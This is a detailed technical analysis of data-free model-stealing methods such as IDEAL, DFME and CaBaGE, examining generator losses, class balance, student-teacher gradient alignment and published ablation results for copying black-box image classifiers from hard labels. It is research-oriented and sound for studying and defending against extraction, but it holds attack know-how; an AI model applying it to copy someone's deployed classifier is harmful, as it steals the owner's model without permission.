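DFMS-HL uses the same negative entropy without the factor of $1/K$. Sanyal and colleagues multiply it by 500 for CIFAR-10 and by 100 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 weight is 1,000 times IDEAL's effective weight, but the two aren't directly comparable, because DFMS-HL adds the entropy to a discriminator's loss, while IDEAL adds it to a cross-entropy. The exact weight hardly affects the student's accuracy, which stayed between 69.1% and 69.7% when Sanyal and colleagues varied the weight from 100 to 1,000.

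In *CaBaGE*, Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024) also include a class-balance loss, alongside a loss that rewards disagreement between two students. They weight the class-balance loss by $4/(10+K)$, which again falls as the number of classes $K$ grows, although they write that the weight should rise.

### Three images, three classes

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the generator produces three images, one intended for each class. The table gives the losses for four sets of predictions. The total loss is the confidence loss plus $5/3$ times the negative entropy.

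| Batch | Student's predictions | Confidence loss | Negative entropy of the average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cats | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for every image | 2.03 | −0.39 | 1.37 |
| One of each, as intended | 0.9 for the intended class, 0.05 for the others | 0.11 | −1.10 | −1.73 |
| One of each, mixed up | 0.9 for a wrong class, 0.05 for the others | 3.00 | −1.10 | 1.16 |
| Undecided | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for every image | 1.10 | −1.10 | −0.73 |

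In the batch of cats, the average prediction equals each individual prediction, so the negative entropy is $0.9\log 0.9 + 2 \times 0.05\log 0.05 \approx -0.39$. With one confident image per class, the average is $1/3$ for each class and the negative entropy falls to $-\log 3 \approx -1.10$.

The confidence loss penalises the batch of cats as well. The image that matches its intended class has a loss of $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$, and the other two have a loss of $-\log 0.05 = 3.00$ each, for an average of 2.03. Replacing the batch of cats with the intended one image of each class lowers the total by 3.10, of which 1.93 comes from the confidence loss and 1.17 from the class-balance loss.

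So the two losses overlap a good deal. When the copier spreads the intended classes evenly, a generator that reaches them all already produces a balanced batch, and the class-balance loss adds nothing to the confidence loss. The overlap grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, if the student gave 0.91 to its top class and 0.01 to each of the others, the class-balance loss would account for only 18% of the same improvement.

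The class-balance loss also gives the same score to a batch where every prediction is spread evenly across the classes as to a batch with one confidently classified image per class, so only the confidence loss separates the two.

Zhang and colleagues say that they added the class-balance loss because the student's predictions were uneven across classes, although they had drawn the intended classes uniformly. If the student had put nearly every image in its intended class, its predictions would have been about as even as the intended classes were. The unevenness therefore means that, even with the confidence loss, the student put many images in the wrong class. One explanation is that the generator gets only a few training steps before its images go to the teacher. Another is that the generator has no way to match its images to the intended classes.

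### The generator never receives the label

IDEAL's generator receives only the noise, and the copier draws new noise and classes independently at every step of the published algorithm. Nothing about a particular $z$ therefore indicates whether the image should be a cat or a frog, so the generator can't learn which class to produce from $z$.

It can still lower the loss, but in the wrong way. Take an image $x$ with prediction $S(x)$, and suppose its intended class is equally likely to be any of the $K$ classes. The expected confidence loss is

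$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log S_k(x) \;\ge\; \log K .$$

The inequality holds because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the numbers' average, and the average of the $S_k(x)$ is $1/K$. The two sides are equal only if every class has probability $1/K$. The expected loss is therefore lowest for an image about which the student is least confident.

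With three classes and labels drawn at random, an image that the student classifies as a cat with probability 0.9 has an expected confidence loss of 2.03, as does an equally confident dog or frog. An undecided image has an expected loss of 1.10. The expected slope of this loss with respect to the student's logit for class $k$ is $S_k(x) - 1/K$, so a training step tends to lower the logit of every class with probability above $1/K$ and raise the logit of every class below it. The class-balance loss doesn't counteract this, because undecided images minimise it too. A batch with one confident image per class has an expected total loss of 0.20, against −0.73 for an undecided batch.

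There are at least three ways to repair this:

- The copier can draw the pairs of noise and class once per epoch and keep them fixed during the generator's steps. The generator can then learn the pairs by heart. However, IDEAL draws new noise for the batch that goes to the teacher, so the confidence would have to carry over to noise outside the list.
- The copier can supply the class to the generator together with the noise, as DaST and the DNN-SYN version of ES Attack do. *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) compares two ways of doing this. Attaching the class to the noise gave images with prominent class features, while multiplying the two gave weird-looking images but better students.
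- The copier can drop the intended class and use the top class of the prediction itself as the label. This is what Chen and colleagues do in DAFL, with the teacher's predictions. The loss for an image becomes $-\log \max_k S_k(x)$, which rewards confidence in any class and requires no pairing.

It is unclear whether the IDEAL code that Zhang and colleagues released includes a repair of this kind, which would keep the pairs of labels and noise fixed. The repository's front page outlines the method and gives some example commands, but it doesn't explain how the program matches labels to noise. Rosenthal and colleagues examined the code for another reason and describe how it alters the generated images, but they don't mention the pairing either.

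Zhang and colleagues' observations suggest that the code differs from the printed procedure. They write that the generator converges quickly on the confidence loss and that, with too many steps, its images fit the student too closely. They also report that their MNIST images of different classes look clearly different. With fresh pairs at every step, longer training should instead make the student less and less confident in its predictions on the generated images. Fixed pairs would fit these observations better, and so would labels taken from the student's own top class. It is also possible that ten noisy steps never bring the generator near the minimum of the expected loss, in which case the calculation above would have little bearing on the images it makes in practice.

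### Removing one loss at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested the two losses by training IDEAL without each of them. The last column is for a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Generator's loss | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 96.32% | 86.91% | 68.82% | 57.95% |
| Without class balance | 95.76% | 83.21% | 62.68% | 54.31% |
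| Without confidence | 15.21% | 12.48% | 10.68% | 9.84% |

The class-balance loss adds about six points on CIFAR-10 and just under four on SVHN and the ImageNet subset. It also adds about half a point on MNIST, but this may well be chance, since Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, found a standard error of 0.34 points when they reran IDEAL on MNIST five times.

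MNIST is a poor test of a generator. Vo and colleagues also trained a student on only uniform noise and the teacher's hard labels. With a budget of 20,000 images, it reached 96.5%, compared with 97.0% for IDEAL on the same budget, so there was very little left for either loss to improve.

Class balance brought a modest gain in IDEAL, but Chen and colleagues found a larger one for DAFL, also on MNIST. Adding it to the confidence loss raised their student's accuracy from 78.8% to 97.3%. Class balance alone gave 88.1%, about the same as the 88.0% they got with an untrained generator, while the confidence loss alone did worse than no training.

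The two methods label images differently, which probably explains much of this. DAFL uses the network's own top class as the label, so a batch of three images confidently classified as cats has a confidence loss of 0.11, the same as a batch with one confidently classified image of each class. Only the class-balance loss stops the generator from producing nothing but cats. IDEAL's intended classes already help prevent this. DFMS-HL, which has no intended classes, gained about six points from class balance, but its discriminator also keeps the images varied by holding them close to the proxy pictures.

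The bottom row of the table is harder to explain. Without the confidence loss, IDEAL's student is at or near the level of guessing on every benchmark, including MNIST, where pure noise would have given it more than 90%. Class balance on its own apparently produced queries far worse than noise. The undecided batch suggests how this could happen. For a restarted generator with only a few steps, the easiest way to even out the average may be to make images that all split the student's probability in the same way. If the teacher then gives all of them the same hard label, the student learns to give that label to everything. Zhang and colleagues don't report which labels the teacher returned, so this is a guess.

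Class balance alone can work well under other conditions. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator only on the student's negative entropy. On CIFAR-10, with a teacher that had 93.0% accuracy, the student reached 88.5% accuracy and its predictions matched the teacher's on 92.1% of images. In the same tests, DFME reached 86.9% accuracy, and a soft-label version of DFMS-HL reached 89.6%.

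Liu and colleagues had soft labels and 20 million queries, 80 times IDEAL's budget, and they kept the same generator throughout. The soft labels probably matter most. If a batch of similar images all come back as "cat", the hard labels repeat the same information, whereas ten probabilities per image still show how the images differ. But no experiment varies these conditions separately, so we can't attribute the collapse in the bottom row to any one of them. The collapse is evidence that IDEAL needs its confidence loss, but much weaker evidence that generators trained through a student need one.

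Liu and colleagues also tried two other versions of their loss. One averages the entropies of the individual predictions, so it is lowest when the student is undecided about every image. Randomly paired labels would give IDEAL's confidence loss the same target. With this version, the student still copied the teacher well, though not as well as with the original loss. So even if the printed version of IDEAL steers its generator towards images that leave the student undecided, the student can still copy the teacher well, at least when soft labels and millions of queries are available.

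The other version counts only the student's top class for each image. This also worked, which is strange because backpropagating through hard labels gives a gradient of zero. Unless the code works around this, the generator in that test received no training. Much of the student's accuracy would then come from the large number of queries and from the generator's convolutional layers, which turn noise into smooth patterns even when untrained.

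### Balanced in whose eyes?

Because the class-balance loss uses the student's predictions, a batch can be even by the student's count and lopsided by the teacher's.

In the batch of three images that the student confidently classifies as a cat, a dog and a frog, its average prediction is a third for each class, and the negative entropy is at its minimum of −1.10. If the teacher labels the same images "cat", "cat" and "dog", its class shares are two thirds, one third and zero, the negative entropy is −0.64, and the student gets no example of a frog. The copier can calculate this second value once the labels are in but can't train the generator on it, because hard labels provide no gradient.

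The error can correct itself. After training on the three labels, the student will give similar images a lower probability of being frogs. The class-balance loss on such images then rises, which pushes the generator towards images that the student scores higher for "frog". This helps if the teacher labels some of those images "frog". If the teacher has never returned that label, the student has learned only from images that aren't frogs, so its gradients for that class are guesswork.

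In one experiment, balancing the classes predicted by the student also balanced the teacher's. Sanyal and colleagues plotted the distribution of DFMS-HL's images over the classes of a CIFAR-10 teacher. Before they applied the class-balance loss, classes 1, 4 and 6 (cars, deer and frogs in the benchmark's usual order) had very few images. As training continued with the loss, the images spread evenly over the ten classes. Without it, the distribution stayed skewed. The student had already learned from the proxy images, so the result may not hold for a method that starts without them.

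Liu and colleagues, also using a CIFAR-10 teacher, measured class balance for several kinds of query images as the entropy of the classes the teacher predicted. Raising $e$ to the power of this entropy gives a more readable number, the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

| Images sent to the teacher | Entropy of the teacher's predictions | Equivalent number of equal classes | Student's accuracy |
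|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 1.05 | 2.9 | 18.4% |
| House numbers | 1.10 | 3.0 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 | 32.8% |
| Generator trained on class balance alone | 1.95 | 7.0 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 8.7 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 92.5% |

A generator trained only to balance the student's predictions therefore spread the teacher's predictions over the equivalent of about seven of the ten classes, which is much better than noise but clearly short of even.

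Liu and colleagues conclude from these figures that diversity is the key to a good copy. The faces are good evidence for this, since they are real photographs and did worse than noise. But the figures cover only six kinds of images, and the two that scored highest are also the most like the teacher's training data. Noise had a higher entropy than the house numbers but gave a worse student. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that DFME copied well with images of comparatively low entropy, so balance can't be the whole explanation.

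A copier can also try to correct an uneven batch after the teacher has labelled it. Zhang and colleagues tested two standard remedies for unbalanced training data, LDAM and CB-Focal, which change the student's loss so that rare classes count for more. On CIFAR-10, LDAM gave 62.1% and CB-Focal 63.3%, against 68.8% for IDEAL with its usual class-balance loss. Neither did much better than IDEAL without that loss, which reached 62.7%. On SVHN, LDAM gave 82.2% and CB-Focal 81.6%, against 87.7% for IDEAL with the loss. These results make sense if some classes are nearly absent from the teacher's labels, because extra weight on a class with two images makes the student fit those two images harder and has no effect on a class with no images.

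Zhang and colleagues attribute the better result to having "the same number of samples in each class", but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. The loss encourages the student's predictions to be spread evenly across classes while the generator trains. The final batch is generated from new noise, though, and the teacher may not assign the same number of its images to each class.

CaBaGE corrects the class balance in two places, using the teacher's labels in one and the students' predictions in the other. To balance by the teacher's labels, the copier stores every labelled image in a memory with a separate compartment for each class the teacher has returned. The students then train repeatedly on equal numbers of images from each compartment, which, as in MAZE, takes no extra queries. When a compartment is full, new images are most likely to replace those that are easy for the students.

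Rosenthal and colleagues added this memory to DisGUIDE, an earlier method with two students and a simpler memory, and compared the results in 13 settings. The largest gain came with a simple fully connected network on MNIST. Without the new memory, accuracy was 11.35% in all nine runs. That is the share of ones in the MNIST test images, so the copy was almost certainly classifying every image as a 1. The new memory raised accuracy to 48.6%. A similar network on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing images, went from 42.3% to 72.8%. The memory made little difference where the copy was already good. It brought a statistically significant improvement in four settings and a significant loss in one.

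The second correction is applied before the copier queries the teacher. The generators produce 1,000 images, and the copier picks 250 of them to send. It takes equal numbers from each class, as classified by the students, and favors images on which the students disagree. Adding this selection raised average accuracy in seven of the 13 settings and lowered it in six. Rosenthal and colleagues still count it as an improvement, because it raised the number of settings in which the method significantly beat DisGUIDE from eight to ten.

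These results support balancing by the teacher's labels, especially when a student predicts the same class every time, because its predictions then don't show which classes are missing. But they don't isolate the effect of balance, because both corrections also favour difficult images.

Equal class shares could be the wrong target if the teacher learned from uneven data. Liu and colleagues trained a teacher on a mildly imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with between 3,200 and 5,000 images per class, so the largest class was only about one and a half times the size of the smallest. Their generator still aimed for equal shares, and the student trained with it reached 78.3% accuracy, slightly above DFME's 77.6%. Rosenthal and colleagues list teachers trained on unbalanced classes among the cases that neither their method nor earlier ones had addressed.

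## When do the student's gradients point the right way?

IDEAL trains its generator on the student's loss, although the aim is to find images that suit the teacher. Write $L_T$ for the generator's loss computed with the teacher and $L_S$ for the same loss computed with the student, and let $g_T$ and $g_S$ be their gradients with respect to the generator's parameters. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the student's loss changes the teacher's by

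$$L_T(\theta_G - \eta\, g_S) - L_T(\theta_G) \approx -\eta\; g_T \cdot g_S .$$

The inner product $g_T \cdot g_S$ is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. If it is positive, the gradients are less than 90° apart and the step lowers the teacher's loss too. This requirement is weak because the student can get the size of every slope wrong, and the sign of many, as long as the sum is positive. However, the approximation holds only for small steps, and the steps have to be smaller when the gradients are less aligned.

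The same condition appears in the theory of training with biased gradients, meaning gradients that are wrong on average. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compare the assumptions that earlier researchers had made and propose a more general one. For an estimate $g$ of the true gradient $\nabla f$, it requires

$$\nabla f \cdot \mathbb{E}[g] \;\ge\; b\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 - c ,$$

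where $b$ and $c$ are constants, along with a limit on the size of the estimate. The constant $c$ allows some steps in the wrong direction where the true gradient is small. Limiting the size alone wouldn't be enough, they point out, because an estimate pointing exactly the wrong way would pass.

Researchers usually compare gradients with respect to the image, not the generator's parameters, and the two comparisons can disagree. If $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the image gradients, $g_T$ and $g_S$ are the parameter gradients, and $J$ is the Jacobian $\partial x/\partial\theta_G$, then $g_T \cdot g_S = h_T^{\top} J J^{\top} h_S$. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ can stretch some directions more than others, so image gradients less than 90° apart can produce parameter gradients more than 90° apart. Adam, the optimiser IDEAL uses for its generator, also rescales each parameter's step. Good alignment between image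 gradients is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee a good step for the generator.

### Free bias or expensive noise

Forward differences estimate the gradient of the right loss, but very noisily. The usual measure of alignment between two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a 32×32 colour image, which has $D = 3{,}072$ numbers, the expected cosine of a one-direction estimate can be derived in a few lines.

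1. Let $v$ be the direction of the true gradient and $u$ a random direction, both of length one. Rotate the axes so that $v$ lies along the first. The cosine between them is then just the first entry of $u$.
2. The squares of the 3,072 entries of $u$ add up to one, and no entry is special, so each square averages $1/3{,}072$. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.018$.
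3. With this many dimensions, a single entry of $u$ follows a normal distribution almost exactly, and the average size of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its root mean square.
4. Forward differences multiply $u$ by the measured slope, which turns it round if it points downhill. Only the size of the cosine matters, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 3{,}072}} \approx 0.014 .$$

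The estimated gradient is about 89.2° from the true gradient. Estimates this poor can still train DFME's generator because they almost always point slightly uphill. Truong and colleagues confirmed this by flipping the sign of the estimates at random, which ruined the copy.

A student's gradient doesn't have to be very accurate to beat an estimate made from random directions. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for the error of an estimate averaged over $q$ such directions. The formula implies that the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is typically $\sqrt{q/(D+q-1)}$, where $D$ is the input dimension. Setting this equal to the student's cosine and solving for $q$ gives the number of random directions needed to match the student's gradient.

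| Cosine between the student's and teacher's image gradients | Random directions that do equally well |
|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 304 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 |

A student with a cosine of 0.1 would thus save 32 queries on every image used to train the generator, one for the image and 31 for its altered versions. Gradients from a different network can be useful. Cheng and colleagues added the gradients of one ImageNet classifier to their random search against another, which cut the average number of queries per adversarial example from 1,309 to 745.

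The table assumes that the student's gradient points to the correct side, but IDEAL never checks this. Cheng and colleagues use queries to estimate the cosine and reverse the borrowed gradient if the cosine is negative. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, also use a borrowed gradient only to choose where to search, then measure the loss on both sides. By their formulas, with one borrowed gradient in 3,072 dimensions, it is best to ignore that gradient if the cosine is below 0.018 and to search only along it if the cosine is above 0.040. Such a check is much harder with hard labels. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) notes that random directions have fairly consistent cosines with the true gradient, whereas the cosines of borrowed gradients are unknown and may differ widely.

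The student's errors also don't average out. Averaging 1,000 random estimates at the same image raises the cosine to about 0.5, because their errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. The same student gives the same gradient at that image every time, so averaging 1,000 copies of it leaves a cosine of 0.1 unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the kind of bias. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, bound the bias $\beta$ by

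$$\lVert \beta \rVert^2 \le m\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 + \zeta^2, \qquad m < 1 .$$

If $\zeta = 0$, the bias shrinks along with the true gradient, and training still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero, but it takes longer. A gradient whose cosine with the true gradient is $\alpha$, scaled to the length that minimizes $m$, has $m = 1-\alpha^2$. Without noise, the bound on the number of steps therefore grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, which is 100 for a cosine of 0.1.

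If $\zeta$ is above zero, part of the bias remains even as the true gradient shrinks. Training can then stall where the squared gradient is about $\zeta^2/(1-m)$, and smaller steps don't help. Training can also diverge. For example, if the true slope is 1 and the bias is −2, the estimated slope is −1 and every step goes the wrong way. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) finds that the effect of a constant bias never vanishes with adaptive step sizes either.

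These results describe long training on a fixed loss. IDEAL's generator takes only five or ten steps before it restarts with a slightly different student, so it may never get far enough to stall. The direction of the first few steps matters more, and the evidence on that is fairly encouraging. Cheng and colleagues found that the borrowed gradient was useful at the start of an attack and became less so with each step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues similarly found, in a small artificial problem with a deliberately biased gradient, that their method made quick progress by following the gradient, then had to fall back on random search.

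### A direct comparison, but of another loss

Beetham and colleagues compared estimated gradients with true ones in experiments where they had full access to the teacher. Their method trains two students and rewards the generator for images on which the two disagree. They compared the gradient of this disagreement with respect to the image with the gradient when the teacher replaces the second student. They also compared DFME's forward-difference estimates with the true gradients.

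They measured the distance between the two gradients after scaling. If both have length one, the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, which is 0 for a perfect match, 1.41 at right angles and 2 for opposite directions. By the calculation above, one random direction should score about 1.40, only slightly better than a right angle.

The two students' gradients were closer to the true gradient than forward differences were, on both generated images and real CIFAR-10 test images. This held with hard labels and a cross-entropy loss, and with soft labels and the L1 loss. The soft-label result is more impressive because forward differences depend on soft labels.

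This evidence supports IDEAL only indirectly. Beetham and colleagues write that in their method "the student model gradients are not used as a direct proxy" for the teacher's. Their loss compares two models, and its true and substituted versions share one of them, a student. Some of the agreement between the two versions' gradients may come from this shared student, even if the other student imitates the teacher poorly. In contrast, the true version of the confidence loss, $-\log T_y(x)$, depends only on the teacher, so the student has to supply the whole gradient. A direct test would measure the cosine between the gradients of $-\log S_y(x)$ and $-\log T_y(x)$ on IDEAL's own images throughout training. Zhang and colleagues don't report one, although they trained their own teachers and could have computed it.

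Another experiment by Beetham and colleagues is closer to how IDEAL uses the student. It tested targeted attacks, which alter a photograph slightly to make a classifier return a chosen class. These attacks typically follow a cross-entropy gradient for that class, as the confidence loss does. Beetham and colleagues computed the alterations on students and tried them on the CIFAR-10 teacher. With repeated small steps, the attack succeeded 33.4% of the time using a student trained on hard labels and 62.0% using one trained on soft labels. The success rate was 76.3% using the teacher's own gradients and 28.3% using those of a separate model trained on the teacher's real data.

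So a student trained only on synthetic images can have gradients that are quite informative about the teacher. But these students were trained with 20 million queries, and the attacks started from real photographs. IDEAL needs useful gradients on synthetic images, with a budget of 250,000 queries.

### Ten steps, fifty steps and no restart

Zhang and colleagues tested their warning about training the generator for too long by changing the number of generator steps in each epoch.

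| Generator steps per epoch | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.36% | 30.25% | 26.38% |
| 5 | 96.51% | 57.56% | 52.59% |
| 10 | 95.24% | 68.82% | 57.95% |
| 30 | 88.75% | 62.45% | 48.67% |
| 50 | 80.15% | 58.69% | 41.73% |

Three steps are too few because the generator has just restarted and has had almost no training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to poor images, but looking like noise can't be the whole problem. On MNIST, the student did much worse with three steps than the student that Vo and colleagues trained on pure noise, which reached 96.5%. A barely trained generator may turn different random numbers into nearly the same image, in which case the teacher keeps returning the same few labels.

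On CIFAR-10, going from three steps to five adds 27 points, and going from five to ten adds another 11. The extra steps use only the student's gradients, so the gradients evidently help. But they may help only by making the images more varied, without making them more like what the teacher classifies as a cat or a frog.

After ten steps, accuracy falls. The generator can keep lowering the student's loss, but this no longer improves the queries. The student's training accuracy on the synthetic images was 100% with 50 steps, compared with 63.78% with ten. Zhang and colleagues guess that the student overfits the synthetic data.

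This could happen in two ways. The images might exploit the student's mistakes, in which case the gradients point the wrong way but the teacher's labels are useful corrections. Or the images might be so easy to tell apart that the student fits their labels at once and learns little else. The 100% figure fits the second explanation better, but it isn't conclusive because Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they measured it before or after the student trained on each batch.

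The best number of steps also depends on the task. The choice of five for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10 came from comparing accuracy on real test images, which someone copying a model without data doesn't have. Using the MNIST setting on CIFAR-10 would lose them 11 points of accuracy without their knowing it.

Restarting the generator also helps, most of all on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same generator throughout, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.82% to 55.32%, slightly worse than with restarts every 50 steps. Accuracy fell by between six and seven points on SVHN and the ImageNet subset, and by about one point on MNIST. Over 1,000 epochs of ten steps, a generator that never restarts takes 10,000 steps, so it has far more opportunity to specialise than one restarted every 50 steps. Yet it did clearly better than the generator restarted every 50 steps on MNIST and the ImageNet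 subset, so the number of steps since the last restart can't be the only factor.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the restarted generator's independence from the previous round, which means the copier doesn't have to keep two competing networks in balance. Restarts may also help with the bias. Each new generator starts with different random parameters, so the same student leads it to different images. Part of the student's systematic error would then vary from epoch to epoch, and some of it could average out. The ablation doesn't test which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that every method needs restarts. Liu and colleagues' method and DFME both keep one generator and copy CIFAR-10 well, with soft labels and 20 million queries.

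### How much the teacher's labels repair

The teacher's labels limit the damage when the student's gradients steer the generator badly. Zhang and colleagues tested how much these labels matter on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The student trained with distillation reached 87.65% accuracy on real images, compared with 22.64% for a model trained on the synthetic images without distillation.

The paper doesn't specify which labels the first model was trained on, but without the teacher the obvious choice is the intended classes. If so, training on those classes gave an accuracy barely better than always answering "1", which would be right on about a fifth of SVHN's test images. Images meant to be threes evidently didn't help the model recognize threes in real photographs, but the teacher's labels made those images useful.

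IDEAL's generator never receives the intended class, so in the printed algorithm the labels would be close to random however good the student's gradients were. The 22.64% result is therefore weak evidence about the direction of those gradients, though it is strong evidence for the value of the teacher's labels.

It also doesn't show that the generator is needed, because an SVHN classifier is easy to copy. Truong and colleagues reached 84.1% on SVHN with random noise and 96.0% with CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues got only 39.68% when they distilled with CIFAR-10 photographs. Truong and colleagues had soft labels and trained on up to 50,000 images for 50 epochs, which probably explains much of the 56-point gap, but it is hard to account for all of it.

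### A moving student and moving images

The student's gradients align worst with the teacher's at the start of training. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work on distillation that called the teacher's gradient "indispensable at the beginning of adversarial training". A random student's gradient is about as likely to point away from the teacher's as towards it, so it is no better than the randomly flipped estimates with which DFME failed.

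The flipped estimates stayed useless for the whole run, whereas a student improves as it collects labels. Papernot and colleagues saw the signs of the two models' gradients agree more as training went on, though they used real digits. Progress may be uneven. In another small problem, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a network from scratch to supply gradients, and the quality of those gradients "varies wildly" during the run. The search kept improving, but it could also use measured losses. Truong and colleagues suggest a different remedy, training a rough student on whatever images are available before the generator starts supplying queries. This would avoid the period when the student's gradients are worst, but the method would no longer be data-free.

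Classes that the teacher hasn't yet returned are a similar problem, since the student's gradients for them are guesswork. Beetham and colleagues tested an extreme version in which the copier doesn't know how many classes exist. Their students gained a new output whenever the teacher returned a new label. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74.95%, compared with 78.72% when the number of classes was known. The generator can therefore come across new classes without a gradient that points to them, at least with ten classes and 20 million queries. Some classes remained hard to generate across repeated runs, which looks more like a systematic error than chance.

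Later in training, the student may forget what it learned from earlier images, because every generator update changes the kind of images it sees and it adapts to the new ones. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* attributes large swings in accuracy to this. In one run of the two-student method DisGUIDE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million, and a copier without real test images couldn't tell which was the better point to stop.

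The paper's own method, MetaDFME, tries to keep the images more consistent. It uses meta-learning, which means training a network so that a few further steps will adapt it to a new task. Each round goes as follows:

1. The copier makes a temporary copy of the generator and trains it for two steps on the current students. The loss rewards disagreement between them and an even spread of classes.
2. The temporary generator produces the images, and the teacher labels them.
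3. The students train on these images and on older ones from memory.
4. The copier moves the permanent generator, with parameters $\theta_G$, part of the way towards the temporary one, with parameters $\hat{\theta}_G$:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \epsilon\,(\hat{\theta}_G - \theta_G).$$

The permanent generator should gradually learn what images from different rounds have in common, while the temporary one adds what the current students need. With 10 million hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, MetaDFME reached 85.24% and DisGUIDE 81.82%. On CIFAR-100 they reached 56.42% and 50.21%, and on SVHN they were almost equal.

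MetaDFME's accuracy was also steadier than DisGUIDE's for most of the run. In the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 budget, MetaDFME averaged 76.37%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.46 points, against 61.20% ± 2.01 for DisGUIDE. In the first quarter, MetaDFME had the wider interval, ±5.50 against ±3.48. These intervals are an imperfect measure of stability because they describe the average over many checkpoints, which understates how far a single checkpoint can fall. They also widen when accuracy is simply rising fast.

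Training the temporary generator for two steps gave the highest result, 85.24%, compared with 81.00% for one step and 83.22% for five. IDEAL's results also peaked at an intermediate number of steps, but it used a different loss and the differences between step counts were much larger.

MetaDFME improves on DisGUIDE by making the generator more consistent between rounds, yet IDEAL works best when it discards the generator every round. The two methods may be solving different problems. A generator that drifts shows the student one kind of image for a while and then another, which encourages forgetting. Generators that restart independently produce more widely varied images from the outset, so the student may see less of a trend. This explanation is a conjecture, because *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* doesn't measure the shift in the images directly and neither paper tries restarts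 and meta-learning on the same loss.

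## Should the generator seek inputs the student is sure of, or inputs on which students disagree?

IDEAL's confidence loss rewards images that the student already classifies with high probability, which seems an odd way to find out what the student has yet to learn. If the student is sure that an image shows a cat and the teacher also returns "cat", the copier has used a query and learned almost nothing. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, arguing that too many of IDEAL's images are like this.

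An image the student is sure of is of almost no use for training when the teacher agrees, but very useful when the teacher disagrees. If the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the teacher returns "cat", the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit for "cat" is −0.05. If the teacher returns "dog", the slope is 0.95, which is 19 times as large in magnitude.

### What a label is worth

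How often the teacher has to disagree depends on which other images the copier could have sent. Suppose there are two classes and the copier trains two students. The table gives the students' combined cross-entropy on three kinds of image, which roughly measures how much the teacher's label would change the students.

| Image | Student 1 (cat, dog) | Student 2 (cat, dog) | Loss if the teacher returns "cat" | Loss if it returns "dog" |
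|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure of "cat" | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.99 |
| Both undecided | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Each sure of a different class | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The usefulness of an image that both students confidently call a cat depends on whether the teacher contradicts them. On average, it is more useful than an image they are undecided about if the teacher contradicts them more than 22% of the time, and more useful than one they disagree on only if the teacher contradicts them more than half the time.

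IDEAL may fall between these thresholds. If Zhang and colleagues measured the student's training accuracy before training it on each batch, the teacher disagreed with the student on 36% of images when the generator took ten steps, and on none when it took 50. The objection seems right in the 50-step case.

The table also shows that confidence and disagreement aren't opposites. Two students disagree most when each is certain of a different class. When both are undecided about an image near the boundary between classes, they don't disagree if they assign it the same class probabilities.

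However, training on inputs with a large loss doesn't guarantee that the student will classify real photographs well. There is little evidence that confident images lie nearer to recognisable classes and so have labels that carry over better, which would be a reason to use the confidence loss. Zhang and colleagues' MNIST images looked different from class to class, but Pei and colleagues write that their own images and those of existing methods "lack any semantic information". The two-student method DisGUIDE copies a CIFAR-10 classifier well with images that look nothing like the teacher's training data. Removing the confidence loss made IDEAL collapse, but it left only the class-balance loss, so the test doesn't show how a disagreement loss would have done instead.

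### Two students, one set of labels

Beetham and colleagues train two students that start from different random parameters and learn from the same labels. Each cycle of their method, Dual Students, has two parts:

1. The generator makes a batch of images and both students classify them. The copier adjusts the generator once to increase the L1 distance between the students' outputs.
2. The generator makes a new batch, the teacher labels it, and both students train on the labels. The copier repeats this part five times.

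If the two students assign different classes to an image, at most one can match the teacher, so the teacher's label corrects at least one. The second student adds computing time but no queries, since both train on the same labels. At the end, the copier averages the two students' outputs to form the copy.

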